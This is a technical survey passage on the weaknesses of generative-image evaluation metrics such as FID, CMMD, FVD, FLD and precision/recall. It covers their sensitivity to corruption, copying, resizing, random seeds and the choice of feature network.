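Modern generators are more likely to get an image's content wrong, with malformed objects or implausible textures, than to produce black rectangles or speckled pixels, which are rare. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that comes closer to these content errors. It uses VQGAN, a network that encodes an image as a grid of tokens, each standing for a learned visual pattern, and can decode the tokens back into an image. The test replaces each token with a random one with probability $p$ and decodes the result, which puts wrong patterns into the picture instead of speckles.

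Jayasumana and colleagues started with images from Muse, a text-to-image model, and scored them against 30,000 photographs from COCO. At $p = 0.2$ the pictures were visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. Images from Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, gave the same result. They also damaged the COCO photographs themselves and compared them with the clean originals. FID again improved as the damage increased over the first few levels. An exact copy of the originals would have scored zero, the best possible FID, so no damaged set scored better than the undamaged photographs.

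Damaging generated images can lower the FID when the generator has too little variety. Suppose a feature has standard deviation 2 in real images and 1 in generated ones, with equal means. The FID is $(2-1)^2 = 1$. If damage adds independent variation with variance 1.25, the generated standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{1 + 1.25} = 1.5$ and the FID falls to 0.25. This may have happened with the Muse images, but that is a conjecture, and it would not explain the result for real photographs, which start with the right amount of variety.

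FID was also misleading when no damage was added to the images. Muse refines an image over several rounds, and FID got worse even though the pictures visibly improved from one round to the next. In the last five steps of a 100-step Stable Diffusion run, the changes were subtler, and FID worsened over the final two steps.

### The human comparison

Jayasumana and colleagues then asked people to compare images from the full Muse model with images from a version that stopped early. The full model used 24 rounds to build each image and 8 to raise its resolution, while the shortened version used 20 and 3. Both generated images for the same 1,633 prompts from the same random seeds, so the images in each pair had similar content. Three raters judged every pair without knowing which model made which image, and a model won a pair if at least two of them preferred its image.

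| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to unlimited samples | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for the last four measures, so FID, extrapolated FID and KID all gave better scores to the model that lost. Extrapolation removes most of the finite-sample bias, and KID does not fit a Gaussian, yet both still gave the wrong order. The most likely cause is the Inception features, which all three measures use.

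The raters agreed almost perfectly, but they compared only two settings of one model, and the researchers had chosen the second setting to be worse. The raters saw one pair at a time, so they could not judge variety, which FID also measures. If the shortened model produced more varied pictures, FID could have correctly rewarded that variety even if the raters were right about quality. The raters also judged images for one set of prompts, while the scores came from images for COCO captions. The token experiment is harder to dismiss, because randomly replacing parts of an image does not add useful variety.

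### CMMD

The last row of the table gives CMMD (CLIP maximum mean discrepancy), which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed as a replacement for FID. CMMD changes two of FID's three stages. It takes its features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text descriptions. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, several hundred times as many images as Inception-v3 did. CMMD then compares the features using the same three-term formula as KID, but with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma = 10$.

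The formula's true value cannot exceed 2 and is typically very small, so CMMD multiplies the result by 1,000. Like KID, CMMD has an unbiased estimate, and its Gaussian kernel detects differences between distributions that KID and FID can miss.

CMMD got steadily worse as random tokens replaced more of the image, rising from 0.721 to 1.190 at $p = 0.2$, where FID had improved. CMMD improved steadily over the rounds of Muse and the last steps of Stable Diffusion. In a Stable Diffusion test, FID needed more than 20,000 images to settle, while CMMD gave consistent values with much smaller sets. For 30,000 images with 2,048 features each, computing the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds and the kernel distance 0.07 seconds.

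CMMD changes both the features and the formula, so its success does not show how much each change contributed. Jayasumana and colleagues found that CLIP features of the COCO photographs are no more Gaussian than Inception features, so they objected to using the Gaussian formula with either network. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP also lacks the specialised knowledge needed to judge medical images.

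Some researchers now report CMMD alongside FID rather than in place of it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FID, KID, CMMD and a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features for a new sampling method. The method had the lowest DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the lowest CMMD in eight. In the ninth, the generator worked in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent measure there.

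### Flicker in video

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) takes its features from I3D, an action-recognition network. Unlike a single image, a video can flicker even when each frame looks acceptable. Earlier tests shuffled the frames or stitched together frames from different videos. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) argued that generated videos rarely have those faults, and designed distortions that resemble flicker.

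They made two damaged versions of the same real videos. One version stretched or blurred every frame in the same way, so the damage stayed steady. The other used a new random distortion for each frame, so the picture wobbled. To check that the frames themselves were equally bad, Ge and colleagues computed FID on single frames. It differed by at most 1.1% between the two versions. Any larger difference in FVD should therefore come from the flicker. These are the averages over five levels of damage:

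| Videos | FVD, steady damage | FVD, flickering damage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics (faces) | 354 | 367 | 3.6% |
| Something-Something-v2 (handling objects) | 595 | 678 | 14.0% |
| Kinetics-400 (human actions) | 997 | 1,156 | 15.9% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 1,460 | 1,705 | 16.8% |
| Taichi-HD (tai chi) | 1,017 | 1,201 | 18.2% |
| Sky Time-lapse (clouds) | 211 | 286 | 35.7% |

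FVD therefore reacts to flicker, but hardly at all on faces. A slight improvement in the frames can outweigh the flicker. In one example, videos with steady distortion had an FVD of 317.1, while videos with slightly milder but flickering distortion scored better, at 310.5.

No one can derive how much FVD should rise, so Ge and colleagues compared I3D with other networks. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, flickering stretch distortion raised the score about five times as much as with I3D features. To find the cause, they compared two smaller networks trained on the same videos, one to name the action and the other to fill in hidden parts. The network trained to fill in hidden parts was much more sensitive to flicker, which suggests that the training task is the main reason for the difference. A network can often name an action without following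 any movement, since it only needs to detect a saxophone to recognise "playing saxophone", for example.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) splits the distance into contributions from different directions in feature space and gives a compatible explanation. With I3D, directions related to frame appearance account for more of the distance between flickering and real videos than directions related to flicker, while with VideoMAE-v2 the flicker directions account for more.

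### Missing classes and reduced variety

Researchers can also leave each image intact and remove some of the variety from the set. FID increased, as it should, when Sajjadi and colleagues removed classes from CIFAR-10. But an increase in FID does not show whether a set has too little variety or too much, because the score is the same when the real and generated sets are swapped.

ZID, the combined test that Chen used on the two-peaked features, also gives the direction. Part of it compares the similarity among real images with the similarity among generated images. If the generated images resemble each other more than chance would explain, ZID labels them under-dispersed. In tests that made a known fault gradually worse, the ZID score rose, even where FID stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Chen also applied ZID to two diffusion models at increasing levels of guidance, and it identified the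 loss of variety at high levels.

Precision and recall, density and coverage, and similar pairs of measures exist to separate fidelity from diversity. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such pairs on artificial data instead of images. They used 15 simple set-ups, most of which earlier papers had used to expose a fault in one measure or another. For example, two bell curves differ only in their means, or a generator loses nine of ten clusters. For each set-up they fixed in advance what a measure had to do to pass. Some set-ups had more than one criterion, which made 30 in total:

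- 14 criteria required broadly correct behaviour, such as a falling score as two distributions move apart.
- 13 required values close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases.
- The other three concerned the number of real data points, the number of generated ones, and whether rescaling one variable changed the result.

No measure passed more than 18:

| Pair | Fidelity measure, passes out of 30 | Diversity measure, passes out of 30 |
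|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

All twelve measures gave correct results for a simple difference in means, but none did when the distributions differed in only one dimension among many. Most of these measures rely on distances between points, and the matching dimensions obscure the difference in the remaining one. In another test, two cubes of data shared 20% of their volume, so fidelity and diversity should both have been about 0.2, but no measure came close.

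In the cluster test, recall passed when clusters vanished one at a time but failed when nine of the ten shrank together. This is probably because a shrinking cluster still contains a few generated points, whose large spheres continue to include the real ones. Coverage, which uses only the spheres around real points, passed both versions.

Density and coverage have the highest combined total, but they follow changes in quality no better than precision and recall do. On the 14 criteria for broadly correct behaviour, density and precision each passed 8, and coverage and recall each passed 5. Nearly all of the lead comes from the criteria for extreme values, which matter for deciding whether a model is good in absolute terms. This fits with Naeem and colleagues, who complained that precision and recall fail to recognise two identical distributions. Even density is hard to read in absolute terms,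 because it is usually about 1 at best but reached around 200 for some mismatched distributions with many dimensions.

Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that such simple data are unrealistic by arguing that the data isolate one fault at a time and that a measure that fails in easy cases is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. This argument is persuasive for faults that also occur with real images, such as missing clusters. It is less persuasive for the four criteria designed for tables of numbers, two of which test whether a measure can distinguish rounded values from unrounded ones. The totals also give every criterion equal weight, so they are better evidence that each measure has faults than a guide to which one to use for images. The test excluded FID and KID because neither separates fidelity from diversity.

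### Copies of training images

A model that only returns its training images, which Jiralerspong and colleagues call a copycat, gets a near-perfect FID when the training set is the reference. When they used held-out test images as the reference and computed the distance on DINOv2 features, the copycat still beat the best generators they tested. Training and test images come from the same source, so their means and covariances are nearly the same.

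FID can also keep improving after validation loss has stopped falling, as it did in the diffusion experiment by Razafindralambo and colleagues. FID alone can't distinguish better images from closer copies of the training images.

Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed the Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) to penalise copying along with poor fidelity and low diversity. It resembles the Parzen window estimate, with two changes. It works on features instead of pixels, and every generated image gets a window of its own width. The calculation has four steps:

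1. Convert the training, test and generated images into feature vectors.
2. Place a Gaussian on each generated vector.
3. Choose the width $\sigma_j$ of each Gaussian so that the mixture gives the training images the highest possible likelihood.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the test images under the mixture.

With $d$ features, the score is

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\log p_{\hat\sigma}(\text{test images}) - C,$$

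where the constant $C$ sets the score of an ideal generator to zero. Lower is better.

The third step penalises copying. Suppose one Gaussian is fitted mainly to a single training image at distance $\delta$ from its centre. The log-density at that image is $-d\log\sigma - \delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, which is highest when $\sigma^2 = \delta^2/d$. The Gaussian therefore narrows as the copy gets closer, and its width shrinks to zero for an exact copy. For a test image ten times as far away, the second term is $-100\,\delta^2/(2\sigma^2) = -50d$, a loss of 50 nats per feature. A Gaussian centred on a copied image therefore contributes almost nothing to the likelihood of new images.

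To test FLD, Jiralerspong and colleagues started with PFGM++ images and gradually replaced them with copies of training images. They altered both kinds of image in the same way, such as by blurring or cropping, so that fidelity and diversity stayed roughly constant while copying increased. They then compared each score on the training images with the same score on the test images. The gap in FLD revealed the copying for every alteration, although less clearly for the largest ones. The gap in the Fréchet distance was small and varied erratically. An older statistical test detected copying for all except the largest alterations, but only once copies made up a substantial share of the set.

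FLD also responds to variety. It worsened when the generated set contained fewer CIFAR-10 classes, and when near-duplicates of some generated images replaced the others. The nearly invisible blur and compression affected FLD less than they affected the Fréchet distance.

A good FLD does not rule out copying. Of the three faults, poor fidelity had the largest effect on the score and copying the smallest, except when every image was a copy. On ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had the best FLD of six generators, 1.98, but also the largest gap in favour of training images, 0.99. RQ-Transformer had the worst FLD, 11.55, and a gap of 0.53. Fitting the widths to the training images may produce part of the gap, and Jiralerspong and colleagues regard such gaps on CIFAR-10 as benign when the score on test images is still good. But when they ranked generated CIFAR-10 images by how closely each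 matched a training image, they found near copies from every model they examined, including many of one car that appears several times in the training set.

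## What happens when the same measurement is repeated

Some tests damage photographs to check whether the score responds. Researchers can also keep the method fixed, change a detail that should not matter, and measure how much the score changes. The detail may be the image-resizing software, the copy of Inception-v3, or the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. If such details change FID by half a point, a published lead of half a point is weak evidence of a better model. This design tests only repeatability, since a score could be the same every time and still measure the wrong thing.

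### Resizing and compression

Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels a side, so larger images must be shrunk first. Going from 1,024 pixels a side to 299 turns about 12 pixels into one. A sound method averages over all of them, using a wider window for larger reductions. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the common PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID used a fixed-size window that blends the four nearest pixels and ignores the rest. This causes aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false patterns, and makes hair and glasses look noisy.

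To measure the effect, they shrank the same FFHQ photographs in two ways and computed the FID between the two sets, which should be zero. They also scored images from StyleGAN2, a GAN for faces. The reference photographs always went through the same bicubic method with an adjusted window, and only the method for the other set changed:

| Method for the other set | FID, same photographs | FID, StyleGAN2 images |
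|---|---|---|
| Bicubic, adjusted window | 0 | 2.98 |
| Bilinear, adjusted window | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| Bilinear, fixed window (TensorFlow) | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| Bilinear, fixed window (PyTorch) | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Nearest pixel only | 7.43 | 10.67 |

The mismatch more than doubled StyleGAN2's FID, although the generator was the same. Such a mismatch can easily occur because researchers often reuse a reference mean and covariance that another group computed with different software. Using one method for both sets removes most of the problem on FFHQ, where StyleGAN2 scored 2.75 with the fixed window and 2.98 with the adjusted one. On MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art, the scores still differed more widely, at 57.5 and 65.3.

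JPEG compression has a similar effect. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel FFHQ faces at JPEG quality 75, a common default, and compared them with the uncompressed versions. The FID between the two sets was about 21, though a viewer can hardly tell them apart. The FID scores of recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than 1.

Compression can also improve a score. Parmar and colleagues measured an FID of 4.00 for a StyleGAN2 trained on church photographs stored as JPEG files of quality 75. When they saved the model's output as JPEG files of quality 87, the FID fell to 3.48. The generator had learned only some of the traces that JPEG leaves in an image, and compressing the output added more of them. By contrast, rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01.

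Parmar and colleagues released a code library, clean-fid, with the adjusted bicubic method and precomputed statistics for common datasets. Standardised resizing also brought FID closer to KL divergence in the comparison by Betzalel and colleagues. But it can't correct for differences in how researchers prepared the training images. StyleGAN2 models trained on FFHQ averaged an FID of 6.21 when the training photographs were shrunk with the adjusted window and 5.13 with PyTorch's fixed one. The better-prepared photographs gave the worse score, perhaps because they kept more detail for the model to learn.

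### Network weights and class labels

Two copies of Inception-v3 can have the same design and nearly the same accuracy but different weights, because each training run starts from different random numbers. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, scored the same images with the copies supplied by two software libraries, Torch and Keras:

| | Torch | Keras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 77.2% | 77.7% |
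| Inception Score, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 9.74 | 10.85 |
| Inception Score, 50,000 ImageNet images | 63.7 | 65.9 |

The CIFAR-10 score was 11.5% higher with the Keras weights, a difference large enough to account for many claimed improvements. Barratt and Sharma's test shows that Inception Scores from different copies of the network are not comparable, but because they scored only real images, it does not show whether the copies would rank generators differently. They also found that the most widely used code relied on an unusual version of the network with 1,008 categories instead of 1,000.

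The choice of labels also affects FID for ImageNet generators. Most of these models take a class label as input, so the researcher has to choose labels for the 50,000 images. With random labels, each of the 1,000 classes gets 50 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. With balanced labels, each gets exactly 50. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) compares the two protocols on five guided models. Balanced labels lowered FID by 0.11 to 0.15 and reversed the order of the two best models. With random labels, REPA-E scored better than the paper's own model (1.26 against 1.28), but with balanced labels it scored worse (1.15 against 1.13).

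*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) derives the size of this shift from the uneven class counts, which add error to the estimated mean and covariance. For one ImageNet generator, the calculation gives 0.11 at 50,000 images. The shift is a form of finite-sample bias, so it raises scores on average instead of scattering them in both directions as random variation does. Researchers can therefore remove it by agreeing on a protocol, but *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) notes that many papers do not state which one they used. According to *AlphaFlow* (2025), balanced labels can cut FID by up to 10% while barely affecting Fréchet distances based on other networks.

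### Equal tuning budgets for GANs

A new method can also beat an old one because its inventors spent more effort tuning its settings. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, gave seven kinds of GAN the same budget. The GANs had different training objectives but nearly identical networks. For each GAN and dataset, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then retrained the best combination 50 times from different starting weights. These are the mean FIDs and standard deviations for four of the seven, leaving out outlying runs:

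| GAN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating (2014) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

No GAN scored best on every dataset. The version with a gradient penalty was best on celebrity faces but worst of the seven on handwritten digits. A weaker method could also beat a stronger one if it had a larger budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN from the original 2014 paper.

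Their results are less even than that conclusion suggests. The Wasserstein GAN had a lower mean FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, and its 13.7-point lead on CelebA was several times the standard deviation. Equal budgets removed most of the reported advantages, but some real differences remained. The study also used small images and one basic network design, and Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks might separate the methods more. Whatever the ranking, their main recommendation is that papers report the distribution of FIDs that a stated budget produces, because the single best score partly reflects how many attempts the researchers made.

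### Twenty-five trainings of one model

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much FID varies when the recipe stays the same. Their main test used SiT-B/2, a flow-matching model that generates 256-by-256 ImageNet images. They trained it 25 times with different seeds and drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained network, without guidance.

The 250 FIDs ran from 33.59 to 35.69, with a mean of 34.74. Drawing new images from the same network gave FIDs with a standard deviation of 0.14. The averages for the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.44, so retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as resampling did. Researchers who report an error bar usually repeat only the sampling, so the error bar omits the larger variation from retraining.

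Training has three main sources of randomness: the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, and the noise that the method adds to them at every step. Dufour and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one of these varying at a time:

| What varied between trainings | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full figure |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise | 0.336 | 77% |
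| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51% |
| None | 0.047 | 11% |

If the sources were independent, their variances (the squared standard deviations) would add up to the total variance. They are 59%, 45% and 25% of it, or 129% altogether, so the effects are not independent. Dufour and colleagues found further evidence of this in a second experiment, which combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 combinations of data order and noise. The set with the best average FID had the best score in only 5 of the 15 combinations. A researcher therefore cannot find one lucky set of initial weights and rely on it in later trainings.

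The last row of the table covers 24 training runs with identical seeds. Parallel processors add numbers in slightly different orders, which causes small rounding differences. These grew until the final weights differed by 5 to 6%, but FID barely varied between runs.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation. Dufour and colleagues trained four sizes of SiT for up to 2 million steps and scored them at 76 points along the way. The standard deviation between trainings ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the luckiest of 25 trainings scored as well after 1 million steps as the unluckiest did after 2 million. Two typical trainings would be much closer than these extremes. Still, researchers who train each method only once could mistake luck for a faster method.

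### Tuned guidance and other measures

Most published scores are measured with guidance, so Dufour and colleagues also tuned the guidance strength for each of the 250 combinations of network and sampling seed, using about 14 FID evaluations per combination. The mean FID dropped from 34.74 to 7.42, and the spread between trainings fell from 1.26% to 0.67% of the mean.

Eight of the 25 networks also moved by at least five places in the ranking, so the best network without guidance may not be the best with it. On the guided images, the spread between trainings fell by more than half for precision, density and coverage, but rose from 0.39% to 1.16% for recall. The spread of the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features barely changed, from 0.86% before tuning to 0.94% after.

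Rescoring the original unguided images with other measures gave these standard deviations, as percentages of each measure's mean:

| Measure | Retraining | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 1.26% | 0.39% |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | 0.86% | 0.18% |
| Precision | 0.67% | 0.59% |
| Density | 1.19% | 0.85% |
| Coverage | 0.78% | 0.70% |
| Recall | 0.39% | 1.39% |

Recall is the only measure for which resampling matters more. Its spheres surround the generated images, so they move with every new sample, while the spheres used for precision, density and coverage surround the real images and stay fixed.

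A small percentage doesn't make a measure better, because the gaps between models may also be small on its scale.

### Repeating only part of the process

Error bars in other papers cover different parts of this variation. *NoiseRater* (2026), which selects the noise used in training, repeated its trainings three times and found standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.13 at FIDs of around 60. All of these runs continued from one network that had already trained for 400,000 steps, so they shared most of their history. By the 1.3% figure, trainings from scratch would vary by about 0.8. The method's gains of 1.4 to 1.7 points are much larger than the variation among runs from that starting network, but trainings from scratch would be a harder test.

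Researchers who can repeat only the sampling, and not the training, can still reduce noise by pairing, which means comparing models on the same seeds and prompts. *Shiva-DiT* (2026), which presents a method for reducing the computation needed to run diffusion models, used the same five seeds and the same prompts for every version of its model. One version beat the reference under all five seeds, by 0.74 to 1.36 points. Pairing removes variation that the two models share, but not the random variation from training each one.

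Reporting the best of several scores biases FID downward. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports the lowest of three FIDs from the same network. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. With the resampling spread of 0.39%, this lowers the reported FID by about 0.3%. Picking the best of three separate trainings would lower it by about 1.1%.

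*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a much larger seed effect, with FID ranging from 21.60 to 31.97 across 1,024 seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each score used one seed for all 10,000 prompts, so every image started from the same noise. Some seeds consistently produced greyscale pictures or borders, and the ranking of seeds largely held for a second set of prompts. An ordinary evaluation uses fresh noise for each image, so these effects of particular starting noise average out.

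### How large a gap has to be

Dufour and colleagues advise treating FID gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting an error bar over several training runs. At a score of 2.00, 1.3% is about 0.03, so the difference between 1.98 and 2.00 would be inconclusive.

A gap above 1.3% is not necessarily real, however. The figure is one standard deviation for a single training, and a comparison involves two. The difference between two independent trainings has a standard deviation of

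$$\sqrt{2} \times 1.3\% \approx 1.8\%.$$

If the scores are normally distributed, two trainings of the same recipe will differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time, and by more than about 3.6% in fewer than one comparison in twenty. At a score of 2.00, a 3.6% gap is 0.07. Dufour and colleagues use stricter limits elsewhere in the paper, 2% in their advice to practitioners and 3 to 4% in their discussion of model size.

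The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trainings, so training each recipe eight times lowers it from 3.6% to about 1.3%. Few groups can train a large model that many times. The experiments in *The FID Lottery* took about 100,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

These percentages come from one model family, trained by one method on one dataset, and may not carry over to others. Even within that family, the spread ranged from about 1% to 3.5% in shorter trainings with tuned guidance, depending on the model's size and the learning rate. The average scores in the main experiments were all 7 or higher, so the 0.03 and 0.07 at a score of 2.00 are extrapolations. The variation may not shrink in proportion to FID at such low scores, in which case the real thresholds would be higher.

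## What happens when the feature network is replaced

FID detects a difference between real and generated images only if the difference changes their Inception-v3 features. To test how much the results depend on that network, researchers score the same images with the same formula, using features from several networks, and compare the resulting rankings of the generative models. If the ranking changes, the score depends on the network, but deciding which network is right requires an outside standard, such as human judgement or the usefulness of the images for some task.

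Changing the scale of a network's features can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose a network outputs two features, one for texture and one for shape. Generator A's averages are off by 1 in texture and 3 in shape, generator B's are off by 3 in texture and 1 in shape, and both have the right covariance. Their Fréchet distances are equal, at $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. A second network outputs the same features but with the texture values doubled, so A scores $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$ and B scores $6^2 + 1^2 = 37$. A third network doubles the shape values instead, so A scores 37 and B scores 13. All three networks extract the same information and differ only in how large they make each feature.

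### Texture, categories and training without labels

Inception-v3 can respond more to texture than to shape, according to *Facial Image Feature Analysis and its Specialization for Fréchet Distance and Neighborhoods* (2024), which attributes this to heavy random cropping during training. For example, fur is a more dependable clue to a cat than its outline, because a crop may cut off the outline but usually leaves plenty of fur.

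The ImageNet categories also shape the features. Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023), in *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, give an example with two photographs of one person and one of another person. Inception-v3 classified one photograph of the first person as "groom" and the other two photographs as "microphone". Its features for the two "microphone" photographs were similar, although the photographs showed different people. FID can therefore give a generator a better score for matching the mix of ImageNet categories in the real images, an effect that *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) investigates.

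Jung and Keuper (2021), in *Internalized Biases in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that replacing Inception-v3 with other image classifiers only biased the ranking of GANs in other ways.

Morozov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation*, recommended self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Such a network typically learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two crops, and different features to other pictures. They found that these features ranked GANs more reasonably on datasets other than ImageNet, both by Fréchet distance and by precision and recall. This finding also depends on an outside standard, because judging whether a ranking is reasonable requires some idea of which GANs are better.

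### Matched pairs of faces

Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, measured what different networks respond to in a face. Real photographs are awkward for this because attributes occur together. Older people wear glasses more often, for example, so a set with more glasses also has more wrinkles. Kabra and Balakrishnan therefore generated 1,427 faces with light skin, short hair and no hats, glasses or make-up, and edited each face to change one attribute at a time. They then assembled pairs of image sets in which the share of faces with that attribute differed by anything from 0 to 100%, and computed the Fréchet distance with six networks:

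- Inception-v3.
- CLIP.
- SwAV, a self-supervised network, trained on ImageNet.
- SwAV trained on FFHQ faces.
- FairFace, which classifies race, age and gender.
- An identity network, which recognises individual people.

Inception-v3 and the ImageNet version of SwAV both responded most to hats, and very little to wrinkles, chubbiness or frowning. Training without labels, as SwAV does, therefore did not remove the influence of the training images. FairFace responded far more to hair length than the other two face networks did, probably because hair length is a clue to perceived gender. A network trained to identify people has to ignore hair length, because the same person's hair can be long in one photo and short in another.

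In a second test, Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred one region at a time in real photographs. Blurring the eyes hardly affected the distance with Inception-v3 or either version of SwAV. With FairFace, blurring the eyes, nose or mouth also had little effect, even though the network was trained only on faces. CLIP responded to blurring in every region. Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend using CLIP rather than networks trained on ImageNet, and using several networks together.

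The edits had some side effects. Adding glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, and adding wrinkles made the eyes squint. The six networks differ in design and size as well as training, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of training.

### When rankings change and when they do not

Kabra and Balakrishnan also scored four face generators with each network, comparing 50,000 generated faces with the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ. LDM is a diffusion model, EG3D is a GAN that models faces in three dimensions, and NVAE is a variational autoencoder. The networks use different scales, so only scores in the same column are comparable:

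| Generator | Inception-v3 | CLIP | SwAV (ImageNet) | FairFace | SwAV (faces) | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| LDM | 10.0 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| EG3D | 16.5 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 34.2 | 9.2 | 162.0 |
| NVAE | 35.9 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 56.9 | 5.8 | 44.1 |

The first four networks rank the generators in the same order. SwAV trained on faces swaps the last two, putting LDM ahead of StyleGAN2, and the identity network also ranks LDM above StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2's recall was 50.2% with Inception features but only 3.5% with identity features. Kabra and Balakrishnan suspect that LDM produces a wider range of people.

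Tissue images resemble ImageNet much less than faces do. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared Inception-v3 with five networks trained on pathology images, using about 500,000 small square tiles cut from 2,119 microscope slides of breast tissue. They first split one collection into two halves of 25,000 tiles each and measured the Fréchet distance between them. For the same tiles, the distance ranged from 5.9 with the network Phikon-v2 to 175.2 with Virchow2. Much of this spread comes from the scale of the features, since doubling every feature quadruples the Fréchet distance.

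Bhat and colleagues therefore divide each score by the network's own distance between two halves of the real data, which they call its floor. The ratio removes the scale but depends on the number of images. The floor is mostly finite-sample bias, so it shrinks as the sample grows, and the ratio for a genuine difference rises. Ratios are therefore comparable only at the same number of images.

They then used the ratio to score two tissue generators, a diffusion model called PixCell-256 and a flow-based model called CytoSyn. Lower is better:

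| Network | PixCell-256 | CytoSyn |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| Phikon-v2 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| CONCH | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| UNI2-h | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Virchow2 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.59 | 1.44 |

PixCell-256 ranks first only under Inception-v3. Bhat and colleagues explain the disagreement by sorting the networks into two groups. For the difference between two hospital collections, the first three networks in the table gave ratios between 16 and 17, and the other three gave ratios between 7 and 8. The table does not support their claim that this split decides which generator looks more realistic, because CONCH is in the more sensitive group with Inception-v3 yet gives CytoSyn its largest lead. The comparison of the generators was also uneven, because PixCell-256 received guiding information for each image and CytoSyn did not. Bhat and colleagues recommend reporting the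 ratio under more than one network, along with recall.

For retinal images, by contrast, changing the network barely changed the ranking. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 24 sets of generated images with seven measures, which used Inception-v3, CLIP, DINOv2 and RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. Some sets imitated colour photographs of the back of the eye, and the others imitated cross-sectional scans. Kendall's $\tau$ between two measures was above 0.5 in all but one of 63 comparisons, and above 0.7 in 78% of them.

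This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each ranking covered versions of a single generator, saved at different points in training or run with different numbers of sampling steps. The FID of the GAN, StyleGAN3, ranged from 176 for the worst version to 17 for the best, and almost any network could distinguish such versions. The reversals on faces and tissue came from comparing different kinds of generator, which is the comparison researchers usually need a score for.

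### Checking the networks against a task or a person

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted how useful generated images were for training diagnostic software. Researchers generate such images because hospitals have few real ones of some diseases. The real training set had only 2,616 photographs of eyes with signs of glaucoma that required referral, and 78,537 of eyes without such signs. The team added 75,921 generated photographs of eyes with these signs, trained two classifiers, and tested them on real photographs.

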